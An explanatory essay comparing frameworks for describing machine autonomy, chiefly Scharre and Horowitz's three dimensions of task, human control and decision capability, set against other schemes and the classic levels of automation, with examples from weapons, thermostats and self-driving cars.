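# Decision capability, human control and delegated tasks as separate dimensions of AI autonomy

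## What do people mean when they call a machine autonomous?

Autonomy, in the simplest technical sense, is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. A toaster meets that definition, and so do an airbag, an airliner's autopilot, a landmine and a program that trades shares. People who call a machine autonomous therefore tend to mean something narrower. Some mean that the machine copes well with situations its designers did not foresee. Others mean that no human controls it while it works, and others that people have entrusted it with many tasks or with very serious ones.

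Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that these meanings correspond to three independent dimensions, and that a machine can be more or less autonomous along each. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the Pentagon working group behind the department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Michael Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. They wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, while governments at the United Nations were debating autonomous weapons without an agreed definition. But the scheme applies to machines of any kind, and many of its examples involve household devices and cars.

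### Why one scale fails

People often rank machines by autonomy on a scale from manual operation to "full autonomy." Many such scales existed by 2015. Scharre and Horowitz observed that the levels rarely matched from one writer to the next, and that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had rejected "levels" of autonomy altogether.

People use the word "autonomous" for several different properties, and a machine can rank high on one and low on another, so a better single scale would not settle disagreements about autonomy. Once someone has armed a landmine, nobody supervises it, yet its mechanism is a simple switch. A self-driving car deals with traffic, lights and pedestrians, and a passenger may still be able to take the wheel. Which of them is more autonomous depends on whether the question is about supervision or skill.

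A single scale ranks every pair of machines, but three dimensions give only a partial order. Machine A is clearly more autonomous than machine B if it scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. If each machine scores higher on a different dimension, the ranking depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Anyone who publishes a single autonomy score has chosen those weights, usually without saying so.

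The confusion has practical consequences. In the interview *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), Scharre recalled heated disagreements at the UN about autonomous systems in which the parties turned out to be talking about different things.

### Who can approve, watch or stop the machine

One dimension is who may approve, watch, stop or override the machine, and when. Scharre and Horowitz called this the human-machine command-and-control relationship and divided it into three grades that are now standard. With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a function for some time, then stops and waits for human input before it continues. With a human *on the loop*, it runs by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, it runs by itself and nobody can intervene. Engineers often call these arrangements semi-autonomous,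 human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous. These names are one source of confusion, because even a simple machine can be "fully autonomous" in this sense.

Weapons provide examples of each grade of autonomy in choosing and attacking a target. In the Second World War, a submarine crew found an enemy ship and then launched a homing torpedo at it, so a human chose the target. Ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot defences can fire at incoming missiles on their own while operators monitor the systems and can stop them. At least 30 countries had such systems or were developing them in 2015. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and attacks enemy radars that its operators did not individually select.

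The grade applies to a particular function in a particular situation, so it can change while the hardware stays the same. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons that restates the scheme, gives a household example. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, works under supervision while its owner is at home and can free it if it gets stuck in the bathroom. When the owner goes out, the human is out of the loop. By that standard, the toaster's grade is debatable. Scharre and Horowitz put humans out of the loop once it is running, but a person in the kitchen can usually stop it.

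The grades are also based on the assumption that the human overrides the machine. But some US fighter aircraft have a system that takes control from a disoriented pilot at the last moment and pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. A fuller description of the control relationship would have to include whether the human or the machine prevails when they conflict.

A human has *formal control* when rules or design give them the power to approve or stop a machine's actions, and *effective control* when they can actually notice a problem and change the outcome in time. The loop grades describe formal control. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledged that missile defence engagements may happen too fast for an operator to prevent a wrong one, so the operator can only stop the system from continuing. This operator is on the loop by definition, and has effective control over later shots but perhaps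 none over the first.

Approval in advance does not guarantee meaningful human control either. In air combat beyond visual range, a computer identifies a possible target and passes the information to the pilot, who cannot see the other aircraft. The pilot decides whether to fire and is plainly in the loop, but the quality of that decision depends on radar data, identification signals and whatever else the pilot knows about the situation. A companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), sets conditions that go well beyond a place in the loop, and an approve button by itself meets none of them. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Designers must have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators must have been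 properly trained.

### How well the machine decides

Decision capability is how well a machine can perceive, judge, plan and act in varied conditions, regardless of what people allow it to do. Scharre and Horowitz called this dimension the complexity of the machine and described three levels that people commonly distinguish. *Automatic* machines, such as toasters, trip wires, mines and old thermostats, respond to their surroundings in simple, mechanical ways. *Automated* machines follow more complex rules, as a programmable thermostat does when it adjusts for the hour and the day. Some people reserve *autonomous* for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could predict directly from the code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk.

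Machines at the bottom of this scale can operate with no human control. In 1849, Austria attacked Venice with unmanned balloons that carried explosives. A speaker quoted by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, counted these balloons as a form of automation, though they make no decisions.

"Complexity" was not an ideal name, since a machine can have many parts and still make poor decisions. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) restated the scheme, crediting Scharre, in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They call this dimension the sophistication of the decision-making process, meaning the machine's ability to govern its own behaviour and deal with uncertainty in its surroundings. A factory robot arm that follows a fixed procedure scores low, however intricate its engineering. So does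 a landmine, whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it falls within a certain range.

Experts disagree about where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins. Some of those Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed treat the difference as one of degree. Others, including the NATO analyst Andrew Williams, make a sharper distinction. In his account, an automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands a higher-level intention and chooses among several courses of action. Its overall activity is predictable, though individual actions may not be. Boulanin and Verbruggen found these labels useful as concepts but hard to apply, because it is difficult in practice to measure which one fits a given system.

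Scharre's own usage supports them. In 2015 he and Horowitz listed self-driving cars among automated systems, but in *Army of None* the self-driving car is the leading example of an autonomous system, because the user specifies a destination and the car works out the individual manoeuvres. The book adds that the distinction is mostly in the mind of the user, since a new machine seems autonomous until people understand how it works, and then they call it "automated". By the time of the interview with Frank Sauer, he considered attempts to define autonomous weapons along this spectrum "largely a fruitless exercise".

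Although the labels are vague, machines do differ in the range of conditions they can handle, and one can try to measure that range directly. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a proposal by the roboticist Sebastian Thrun to relate how far the environment can vary to the mean time between failures, along with other indicators of performance. A single label cannot convey the capability of a machine that runs for a month without failure in an empty corridor but for only ten minutes in a crowded street. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems in Defence*, a later restatement of the three variables, similarly groups reliability and maturity with sophistication.

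### What people have handed over

The remaining dimension is the task set, meaning the functions and decisions handed to the machine and the conditions in which it may perform them. Scharre and Horowitz illustrated it with a toaster and a mine. Both use very simple mechanical switches, and on their account humans are out of the loop once either is activated. Any measure based only on mechanism and supervision will therefore rate them alike and leave out the most important difference, which is that the toaster browns bread and the mine kills people.

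A machine can also be independent of people for one function and dependent on them for another. A self-driving car steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person still chooses the destination and perhaps the route. A thermostat works with nobody in the house but has few functions. For this reason, Scharre and Horowitz thought it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Scharre (2015) extended this objection to "full autonomy" in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, a popular version of the argument. He reasoned that no military system will perform every possible military task on its own, and that even one that has lost contact with its operators is working on a mission people chose, within limits people set.

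"Attacking a target" involves several functions, including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, choosing among them, deciding when to fire, homing in, and detonating. A pilot who fires an air-to-air missile has decided which aircraft to attack but may be unable to recall the missile, so the human is out of the loop during homing. People who rate the autonomy of the missile as a whole will therefore reach different answers depending on which function they have in mind.

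A description of a machine's autonomy should also include the conditions in which it operates. A homing missile and a loitering munition can both detect a target and steer into it, but much of the difference between them is the space and time in which people let them operate. Crews launch the homing missile at a particular target, and its seeker has a narrow field of view and little time to search. The loitering munition may roam a wide area until something of the right class appears.

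Scharre told UN delegates in April 2015 that he considered the delegated task the most important of the three dimensions (CNAS, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015). He explained that the task of selecting and engaging targets would set an autonomous weapon apart, and that such a weapon need not be very intelligent. Some legal definitions also distinguish autonomous weapons by this task.

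Boulanin and Verbruggen also organised their study by function. They pointed out that both the control relationship and the sophistication of decision-making can vary between functions of the same system. The operator's ability to control or cancel a function can also change during a mission. They used the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation as the mission, the environment or legal constraints require. An accurate description of a large system would therefore list the capability and control for each function, along with the date or mission phase to which they apply.

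### Three meanings of "independent"

Scharre and Horowitz wrote that the three dimensions "are independent", and *Army of None* repeats the claim. "Independent" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence for the claim is stronger under some of these meanings than others.

The dimensions may be *different in meaning*, so that describing a machine's intelligence does not describe its supervision or its tasks. They may be *separable* in design, so that an engineer or a commander can set one without changing the others. Or they may be *uncoupled* in use, so that when one changes, the others do not tend to change with it. Dimensions can be separate in one of these senses but not in another. Height and weight, for example, are different quantities, and some tall people are light, but across a population taller people tend to be heavier.

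The 2015 paper uses definitions to make a good case that the three dimensions differ in meaning. How well a machine reasons, who can stop it and what job it does are different questions, and nobody can infer the answer to one from the answer to another.

The examples support treating these dimensions as separate. An unattended thermostat shows that greater freedom from supervision doesn't always require a wide range of functions. The toaster and the mine are alike in mechanism and supervision but do different jobs. In his UN speech, Scharre adds that very intelligent systems can still have a human in or on the loop. A few simple examples are enough here because a single counterexample refutes a claim that one dimension must determine another.

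Scharre and Horowitz chose examples that show the dimensions of autonomy varying separately, so their paper provides no evidence about how often the dimensions change together. They say that more sophisticated reasoning "does not necessarily" transfer control over more tasks to the machine, but it may still usually do so. Finding out would require following many systems over time, or changing one dimension and recording what happens to the others once people are using the machine. The paper attempts neither; its purpose was to clarify the vocabulary before the legal and ethical argument began.

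Scharre and Horowitz's own examples contain hints that the dimensions affect one another. The task affects the control relationship in missile defence, where operators are on the loop rather than in it because they have no time to approve each shot. Machine capability also affects control in their account of guided munitions, which they say have given humans greater control over the use of force because a military that can hit one building no longer needs to carpet-bomb a city.

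*Army of None* gives a small counterexample. Scharre bought a Nest, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. The night before he came home from a summer holiday, he set it online to 70 degrees Fahrenheit, but he arrived to find the house at 84. He had forgotten to switch off a feature that returned the thermostat to its energy-saving setting when the hallway sensor detected no movement. He still had formal control, which he could exercise even on holiday, but he had lost effective control. He concluded that the features that made the device smarter also made it harder for him to anticipate.

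The same chapter that calls the dimensions independent describes a case in which a thermostat's greater capability weakened a person's control while its job stayed the same. The case involves only one overheated house, and an overlooked setting was partly to blame, so it is weak evidence for any general tendency.

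## Can each dimension change while the other two stay fixed?

Dimensions that affect one another in use may still be separable in design. One way to test this is to look for matched pairs, which are two machines, or two versions of one machine, that differ on one dimension and agree on the other two. A matched pair proves that the dimension can change independently in at least one case, but not that it can in every case. If each dimension had only two settings, there would be eight combinations and twelve pairs of combinations that differ on one dimension. One matched pair per dimension would cover three of those twelve.

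Scharre and Horowitz's survey of weapons and household devices includes examples that could be paired to test each of the three dimensions, although they did not pair the examples themselves. No pair matches perfectly on the other two dimensions.

### Changing who can intervene

Operators can redirect some guided missiles in flight. The Block IV Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, has a communications link through which they can give it a new target. Other guided weapons are "fire and forget", and nobody can recall them after launch. Scharre and Horowitz note that this was normal for projectiles from the sling onward, and that links for redirecting them are very recent. In both cases a person has chosen the target and the missile has to reach it, but the person can change their mind after launch only if the missile has such a link.

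The match is close only if both weapons are cruise missiles. Many fire-and-forget weapons home in on a target's heat, noise or radar reflection, while a cruise missile flies to a location, often by comparing the ground beneath it with an onboard map. A Tomahawk and an air-to-air missile therefore differ in sensing as well as control. Even between two cruise missiles, the one with the link has slightly greater capability and a slightly larger task set, because it can reach a destination entered after launch and commanders can use it against targets they discover while it is in the air. A cleaner comparison would be between a Block IV missile with a working link and the same missile with the link jammed. Designers can make a similar change in software by offering one AI agent at several levels of user involvement.

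The link also gives operators formal control, but being able to redirect a missile helps only if they have current information about the target. Some cruise missiles fly for several hours, and the people who launched them may not have that information just before impact.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, distinguishes human direction of a weapon from human control, which it defines as the ability to intervene in real time. It gives the example of Predator and Reaper drones, which depend completely on human direction because they do not take off, select a target or launch a missile without direct human input. By this distinction, both cruise missiles act on human direction, but only the one with the link allows control in flight. The control relationship may therefore include at least two variables, direction and real-time control,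 and the two missiles differ only in the second.

### Changing the job

The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") homing torpedo of the Second World War and the Israeli Harpy differ in the tasks delegated to them. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Nobody steers either weapon after launch, but the submarine crew had already chosen a ship to attack, whereas the Harpy's operators do not choose a particular radar.

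The Harpy and the torpedo differ in more than their delegated task. The Harpy needs more capability because it has to stay in the air, navigate and recognise a class of target over a wide area. The control relationship also differs, at least in Scharre and Horowitz's classification, which grades the selection of targets. If the graded function were steering after launch, the two weapons would have the same control grade but different tasks. When the function is target selection, delegating the task and removing the human from it are the same change.

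People also keep part of the task when they use the Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that, for loitering weapons in general, humans decide in advance how long the weapon may loiter, where, and what category of target it may attack. They delegate only the choice within those limits.

One weapon used in two ways is a better match. Some air-to-air missiles lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile carries no data about a particular aircraft, so it flies to a point in space, activates its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The pilot relies on tactics and procedures to make sure that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view. A pilot who fired the same missile into a patch of sky without knowing who was there would be leaving the choice of target to the missile. The electronics would be the same, and the pilot could not call the missile back in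 either case. Scharre and Horowitz therefore advise examining the doctrine and procedures for using a weapon as well as its technical specifications.

A submarine crew could have done the same with the Wren by launching it into open water to look for ships. Scharre and Horowitz say this would have been militarily ineffective and wasted a torpedo. So people can change a machine's task set without modifying the machine, but that does not make it good at the new task.

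### Changing how well the machine decides

Two thermostats can differ in decision capability while their task and the human control over them stay the same. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz give the complete algorithm of a very simple one, which turns the air conditioner on if the room is at or above the chosen temperature and off otherwise. It has no memory, whereas the Nest thermostat that Scharre describes learns. Both regulate the temperature of a house, and both keep working when nobody is at home.

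But the Nest also works out what temperature the owner is likely to want at different times, which someone with a mechanical thermostat decides for themselves. The owner can also adjust the Nest over the internet. The more capable thermostat therefore has more tasks delegated to it, and its owner controls it differently.

Improvements to missile seekers come closer to changing decision capability alone. Militaries have spent decades developing countermeasures to confuse enemy seekers and improving their own seekers' ability to tell countermeasures from real targets. With an improved seeker, a person can still choose the target, and the shooter can keep whatever ability they had to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz suggest that more advanced automatic target recognition could likewise help a munition hit the target its operator selected.

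The improvement may not show in every test. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition quickly gets worse as the surroundings become more cluttered or the weather worsens. An engineer who compared two seekers only on a clear day over open ground might therefore find no difference between them.

Each dimension can therefore change while the other two stay nearly fixed. The best evidence comes from changing a single machine or how people use it, because separate products usually differ in several ways.

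### Permission and ability as separate sets

Engineers who put people and software agents in the same team need to adjust such settings while the system is running. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw et al., 2004) proposed a model for doing so. It starts from two properties, which Goodrich and colleagues summarise as self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Bradshaw and colleagues translate these into sets of actions.

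Take a robot that delivers supplies in a hospital. Its *possible* actions are those that someone could carry out in the present situation. If the lift is broken, riding it is not possible for the robot or for anyone else. *Performable* actions are the ones for which this robot has the necessary skills, knowledge and resources. *Permitted* actions are those the hospital's policies allow it to take. An action is *available* if it is both possible and permitted, whether or not the robot is any good at it. It is *achievable* if it is possible, permitted and performable:

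achievable = possible ∩ permitted ∩ performable

where ∩ means "the actions that belong to both sets". Policies can also make an action *obligated*, so that the robot has to perform it. An obligation does not create the ability to meet it. If the hospital obliges the robot to report every delay and its radio fails, the action is obligated and not achievable.

Suppose that ten actions are possible. The robot can perform eight of them and the hospital permits five, with four actions in both groups. The ten actions then divide like this:

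| | Robot can perform | Robot cannot perform |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital permits** | 4 | 1 |
| **Hospital forbids** | 4 | 1 |

Five actions are available and four are achievable. If engineers taught the robot to perform all ten actions, the achievable set would grow from four to five, because the hospital would still forbid the other five. If the hospital instead permitted all ten and the robot learned nothing new, the achievable set would grow from four to eight.

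If both changes happened together, all ten actions would be achievable, a gain of six. The separate gains add up to only five because neither change alone would make achievable the one action that the robot is neither able nor permitted to perform.

A designer can treat the two settings as separate, because the hospital can rewrite its policies without retraining the robot, and the engineers can retrain the robot without consulting the policies. But the effect of changing one setting depends on the other. If the hospital permits nothing, improving the robot's skills makes no action achievable. The robot can also gain skills that have no visible effect until someone relaxes a prohibition. In the example, lifting the hospital's restrictions would make four new actions achievable at once, without any change to the robot.

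The model is a limited test of the three-part scheme. "Permitted" covers what the hospital has handed over but gives little information about who supervises it. A delivery that needs a nurse's approval every time and one that needs none can both count as achievable. The model can record the difference only with an added obligation to ask first, so it represents much of the control relationship as obligations. Counting actions also weights them equally, although unlocking the medicine cabinet matters more than parking in the corridor.

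### A rival set of three

Even if the three dimensions can change separately, another way of dividing autonomy may be more useful. Sartor and Omicini (2016), in *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*, divide it into independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture. They also argue that their three dimensions are orthogonal, meaning that one system can have very different levels of autonomy on each.

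They base these on existing definitions. Independence is the ability to accomplish a task without external direction. This matches the definitions given by the Defense Science Board and the roboticist George Bekey, who adds that the machine should manage this for extended periods in at least some areas of operation. The emphasis on cognition appears in the work of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Russell and Norvig consider an agent autonomous to the extent that it learns what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge.

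Cognitive architecture concerns what happens between input and behaviour. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study delegation between agents, regard a system as autonomous if it interprets its surroundings and acts partly on its own internal states, rather than just reacting to a stimulus. Sartor and Omicini distinguish three aspects of this architecture: adaptiveness, teleology (the pursuit of goals) and multi-level autonomy, in which a system's components may themselves be more or less autonomous.

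The case for orthogonality again rests on examples. A landmine is independent once armed but has no cognitive skills. cartabinaria's *Lesson 12 Intelligent Weapons*, a set of student notes from a course that covered Sartor's views, describes a nearly opposite case, in which a drone gathers information about the wind and its own position, makes predictions, and plans and follows a route, while a human verifies the target and authorises fire. The notes still classify the drone as independent, but that classification depends heavily on the function considered. For the decision to fire, the drone is skilled but dependent on a human.

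The separation between skills and architecture is less convincing. Learning is central to Russell and Norvig's definition, and adaptiveness is one aspect of architecture, so a system that learns well will tend to score highly on both. The two can still differ, but only if the definition of skill excludes learning. For example, a chess program with fixed code may play superbly and never revise its methods.

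The Italian scheme's cognitive skills correspond roughly to decision capability in Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, and its independence corresponds roughly to the control relationship. The second correspondence is loose because independence is partly an ability. For example, a drone may be able to fly a whole mission by itself but not be free to, because its operators insist on flying it remotely. The Italian scheme's cognitive architecture has no clear counterpart in Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, and their task set has none in the Italian scheme.

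Sartor and Omicini's three dimensions can be distinct from one another, and so can Scharre and Horowitz's, because many properties of a machine can vary separately, including its weight and colour. Which three to choose depends on the purpose. Sartor and Omicini were asking who is responsible when an autonomous system is deployed, so it mattered to them how the system's internal workings turn instructions into behaviour. Scharre and Horowitz wanted diplomats to say which functions worried them.

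### Is the task a dimension at all?

Sartor and Omicini leave the task out, which may reflect more than a difference of purpose. One machine can have different levels of control and capability for each task it performs. The task therefore seems to be the thing for which people measure control and capability, rather than a third dimension.

Boulanin and Verbruggen come close to this view in practice. Their study examines autonomy function by function, under five headings: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other systems) and health management (keeping track of the machine's own condition). They recommend that diplomats discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a general category, and set aside "full" autonomy to ask how autonomy transforms human control.

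Robot designers sometimes work in the same order. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) describes levels from teleoperation, where a person drives the robot remotely, to full autonomy. According to Goodrich and colleagues, in the paper's method the designer identifies the tasks before considering capability or control. The designer then asks which parts of the tasks the robot will perform and is capable of performing, and then how a human can influence it.

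Goodrich and colleagues' measure of capability depends explicitly on the task. They define a task environment by its possible states, its starting states, its goal states, the rules by which it changes and a time limit. A robot's *behaviour potential* is the set of all courses of events that its algorithm can produce within the time limit. Its *success potential* is the subset that passes through a goal state. Success potential is undefined without a goal, so on this account a robot's capability can't be assessed until its goal is specified.

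On this view, a description of a machine is a table with one row for each function and two columns, capability and control. Adding a function adds a row, and both of its columns have to be filled in. Holding capability and control fixed has no obvious meaning for the new row, because it has no earlier values. The comparison between the Wren and the Harpy has this problem because target selection is a new row.

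The objection does show that the three dimensions are not similar axes. Capability and control can be roughly ordered from less to more, but task sets can be ordered only when one contains the other. A robot that vacuums and mops has a larger task set than one that only vacuums, but if one robot vacuums and another mows the lawn, neither has the larger set. People can rank unrelated tasks by risk, as they do when they put the mine above the toaster, but someone then has to define risk as a further measure.

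The task set is not redundant, because someone has to choose which rows the table contains, and the two columns don't determine that choice. A toaster and a mine could have identical entries in both columns. Treating the task set as a separate decision is more accurate than treating it as a third scale.

### Combinations that exist only as failures

Some tasks require a minimum of capability, regardless of how humans control the machine. Rotolo's *Artificial Intelligence and New Paradigms of Human Decision Making* describes the extreme case, "open delegation", in which a person hands over a task and leaves much of its execution unspecified. The agent has to choose between known methods, adapt an old plan or build a new one, and find additional information. People delegate in this way because they cannot supply all the knowledge in advance. A machine that can only follow a fixed procedure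 cannot carry out such a task, even if someone delegates it.

Designers can set each dimension separately, but the resulting system may not be able to do its task. For example, they can assign a hard task to a system with low capability and no supervision. Similarly, the Wren can be launched into an empty ocean, but the torpedo will be lost.

Goodrich and colleagues measure how far a machine falls short by its *fulfilment*, which is its success potential divided by its behaviour potential. This is roughly the share of possible courses of events in which the robot reaches its goal without help. Their simple thermostat has a fulfilment of one, because with an adequate air conditioner and enough time it always succeeds. Its behaviour potential is tiny, and it needs no human input only because its task requires so little.

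They also simulated a robot that had to cross a walled grid from one corner to the opposite one, and ran it 50 times from the same start. In the hard version, the robot moved in its intended direction only 40% of the time. The best strategy it could compute kept it near one cell close to the start, because the narrow passages ahead carried too great a risk of hitting a wall. Its fulfilment was low, even though it had the task and nobody was restraining it. In an easier version, it moved as intended 90% of the time, and fulfilment was high. The comparison does not isolate the effect of capability, since the easier version also gave the robot more time and made it value distant rewards more. But it illustrates how an unsupervised machine with a goal can still calculate that it is better to stay where it is.

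The minimum capability also depends on what counts as success. A landmine may stop people crossing a field with almost no capability, but no trigger setting will enable it to attack soldiers and spare civilians. People may therefore disagree about whether a machine is capable enough for a task because they define the task differently.

The minimum can also change after the job is clear. Goodrich and colleagues define a second version of success potential that counts only certain starting states, because it is easy to invent starts from which a robot must fail, such as dropping a ground robot from an aeroplane. Restricting where the robot starts can make an otherwise impossible assignment feasible. Rotolo mentions a broader form of this strategy, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "enveloping", in which people arrange the surroundings to suit what the machine can do.

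Human help can also lower the minimum. Goodrich and colleagues interpret low fulfilment as a measure of how much a robot needs to rely on others. A robot that fails at one doorway may complete its round if someone guides it through, even though its capability and task are the same.

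## What do the classic levels of automation measure?

Engineers were ranking machines on single scales decades before Scharre and Horowitz divided autonomy into three dimensions. The most influential of these scales has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan and Verplank examined how operators and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Completely autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time, and they recommended modest computer help, with people keeping at least the higher-level planning.

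People usually cite a shorter version of the list, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The list below paraphrases it.

| Level | Arrangement | Change from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and does everything without help | |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | The computer finds the options |
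| 3 | The computer offers a few options | The computer discards some |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | The computer picks a favourite |
| 5 | The computer carries out its choice if the human approves | The computer acts, with permission |
| 6 | The computer carries out its choice unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | Silence counts as permission |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the human | The human has no veto beforehand |
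| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the human if asked | The human has to ask |
| 9 | The computer acts, and tells the human if it decides to | The computer controls the reporting |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The human has no say and gets no report |

### Offers, permissions and reports

Levels 1 to 4 differ in what the computer offers the operator. An operator who has to steer an undersea vehicle around a wreck gets no help at level 1, every available route at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. The operator does the steering at all four levels. Moving up these levels enlarges the machine's task set, because the computer takes over finding and comparing routes. It can also reduce effective control, since an operator who sees only one route may never learn that the computer discarded a better one.

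Levels 5 and 6 concern permission. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action, so it will go ahead if the operator is distracted. How much control the veto gives depends on how long the human has to use it, which the scale doesn't specify. In the 1978 version, the computer informed the human in plenty of time to stop it, but the 2000 version mentions only a restricted time, which could be two seconds or two hours.

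From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the human afterwards. At level 9, the computer also decides whether the human should know.

These ten levels only partly match the three loop grades. A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. Above level 6, the grade depends on whether the human can interrupt an action or prevent the next one, which the list does not specify. For example, a missile defence operator who learns of each shot only after the system has fired, but can switch the system off, is at level 7 and still on the loop.

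The list also combines permission and reporting, which can vary separately. Suppose an underwater robot waits for approval before every cut it makes in a cable but keeps no record of its work. It belongs at level 5 for permission and near the top of the list for reporting. A second robot never asks for approval, but it reports continuously and obeys a stop command at any moment. An operator might reasonably feel more in control of the second robot, although its level is higher.

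None of the levels depends on how well the computer chooses. A chess program that only recommends moves is at level 4, even if it plays better than any human. A toaster is at level 7 because it ejects the bread without suggesting this first or waiting for approval, and does so with an audible pop. A silent toaster would be at a higher level, and one with a cancel button might drop to level 6, which is still two levels above the chess program.

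The lower levels do require some ability, since a computer cannot shortlist routes that it cannot find, but a computer that produces a bad shortlist is still at level 3. Above level 4, hardly any step requires a new skill, apart from judging what to report at level 9. Ignoring an operator usually takes less programming than consulting one. A rise from level 5 to level 10 is therefore no evidence of progress in artificial intelligence, and a machine can become much more intelligent without moving up a level.

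### Dividing the task into stages

The ten levels mostly describe one part of a task, choosing what to do. An underwater robot, for example, has to collect sonar readings, and someone or something has to interpret them, before anyone can choose a route. The robot then has to move. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore proposed that designers consider four classes of function separately: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A system can have a different level of automation for each, from fully manual to fully automatic.

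The earlier example of a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range illustrates how such a profile works. The ratings here are rough because the ten levels fit only the decision stage well; it is hard to say, for example, what vetoing a radar echo would mean.

| Stage | Work in this case | Who does it | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detecting a distant aircraft | Mostly the radar | High |
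| Information analysis | Working out whether it may be hostile | Mostly the computer, with the pilot's own knowledge of the situation | Fairly high |
| Decision and action selection | Deciding whether to fire | The pilot | Low |
| Action implementation | Steering the missile to the target | The missile | High |

Anyone who gave the whole engagement a single level would have to rate it either low, because the pilot decides, or high, because machines do most of the work. The profile avoids that choice and also shows where the pilot's control is vulnerable. A mistake at the analysis stage can lead the pilot to approve a wrong shot, even though the decision stage has a low level of automation.

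The stage of automation describes part of the delegated tasks, and the level describes part of the human control. The stages show which part of a job the machine does but not what the job is, so an explosive mine and a toaster may have nearly the same profile of stages and levels.

In this model, capability is a reason for choosing one level over another. Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge a proposed level mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000), another paper on the same model, lists four areas of human performance to check: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. A designer who followed this advice would give an unreliable computer less authority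 than a reliable one. Capability and authority would therefore tend to rise and fall together across that designer's products, even though the definition of each level doesn't include capability.

### The driving levels

The levels that most car buyers have heard of come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014 and has revised several times. It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and at Level 0 the human does all the driving. In the standard, the *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The *operational design domain* is the conditions in which the manufacturer intends a feature to work, such as motorways in dry weather.

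| Step | What the system takes over | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Either steering or speed control | Adds a driving subtask |
| 1 to 2 | Both steering and speed control | Adds another driving subtask |
| 2 to 3 | Watching the road and responding to objects and events | Moves monitoring to the machine |
| 3 to 4 | Bringing the car to safety if something fails or the car leaves its intended conditions | Moves fallback to the machine |
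| 4 to 5 | Driving in all conditions that a human driver could manage | Widens the driving conditions |

The steps between levels change different things, although the levels are numbered as a single scale. The steps to Levels 1 and 2 add to the tasks the car performs, while the driver continues to supervise. The step to Level 3 adds further tasks and also changes the control relationship, because the driver may stop watching and only has to take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, the car no longer needs anyone to be ready to take over. The step to Level 5 changes neither supervision nor the driving functions, but removes the limits on where and when the car may perform them.

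SAE's levels also differ slightly from the loop grades in that they describe what the human has to do rather than what the human is able to do. A Level 4 taxi may have a steering wheel and a brake pedal that its passenger can use, but it remains at Level 4 as long as it can drive without the passenger's help. A passenger may therefore be on the loop in one Level 4 taxi and out of it in another.

Under J3016, a car's level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, not how well the car drives when tested. A driverless shuttle that carries people around a single business park at walking pace may be a Level 4 system. A system that can drive thousands of miles of motorway is at Level 2 if its driver must watch throughout. The motorway system may handle a greater variety of traffic, but the manufacturer has kept a human responsible for its mistakes. Capability still matters in practice, because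 a company that claims Level 4 for a car that cannot stop safely by itself has made an irresponsible claim and sold a dangerous car.

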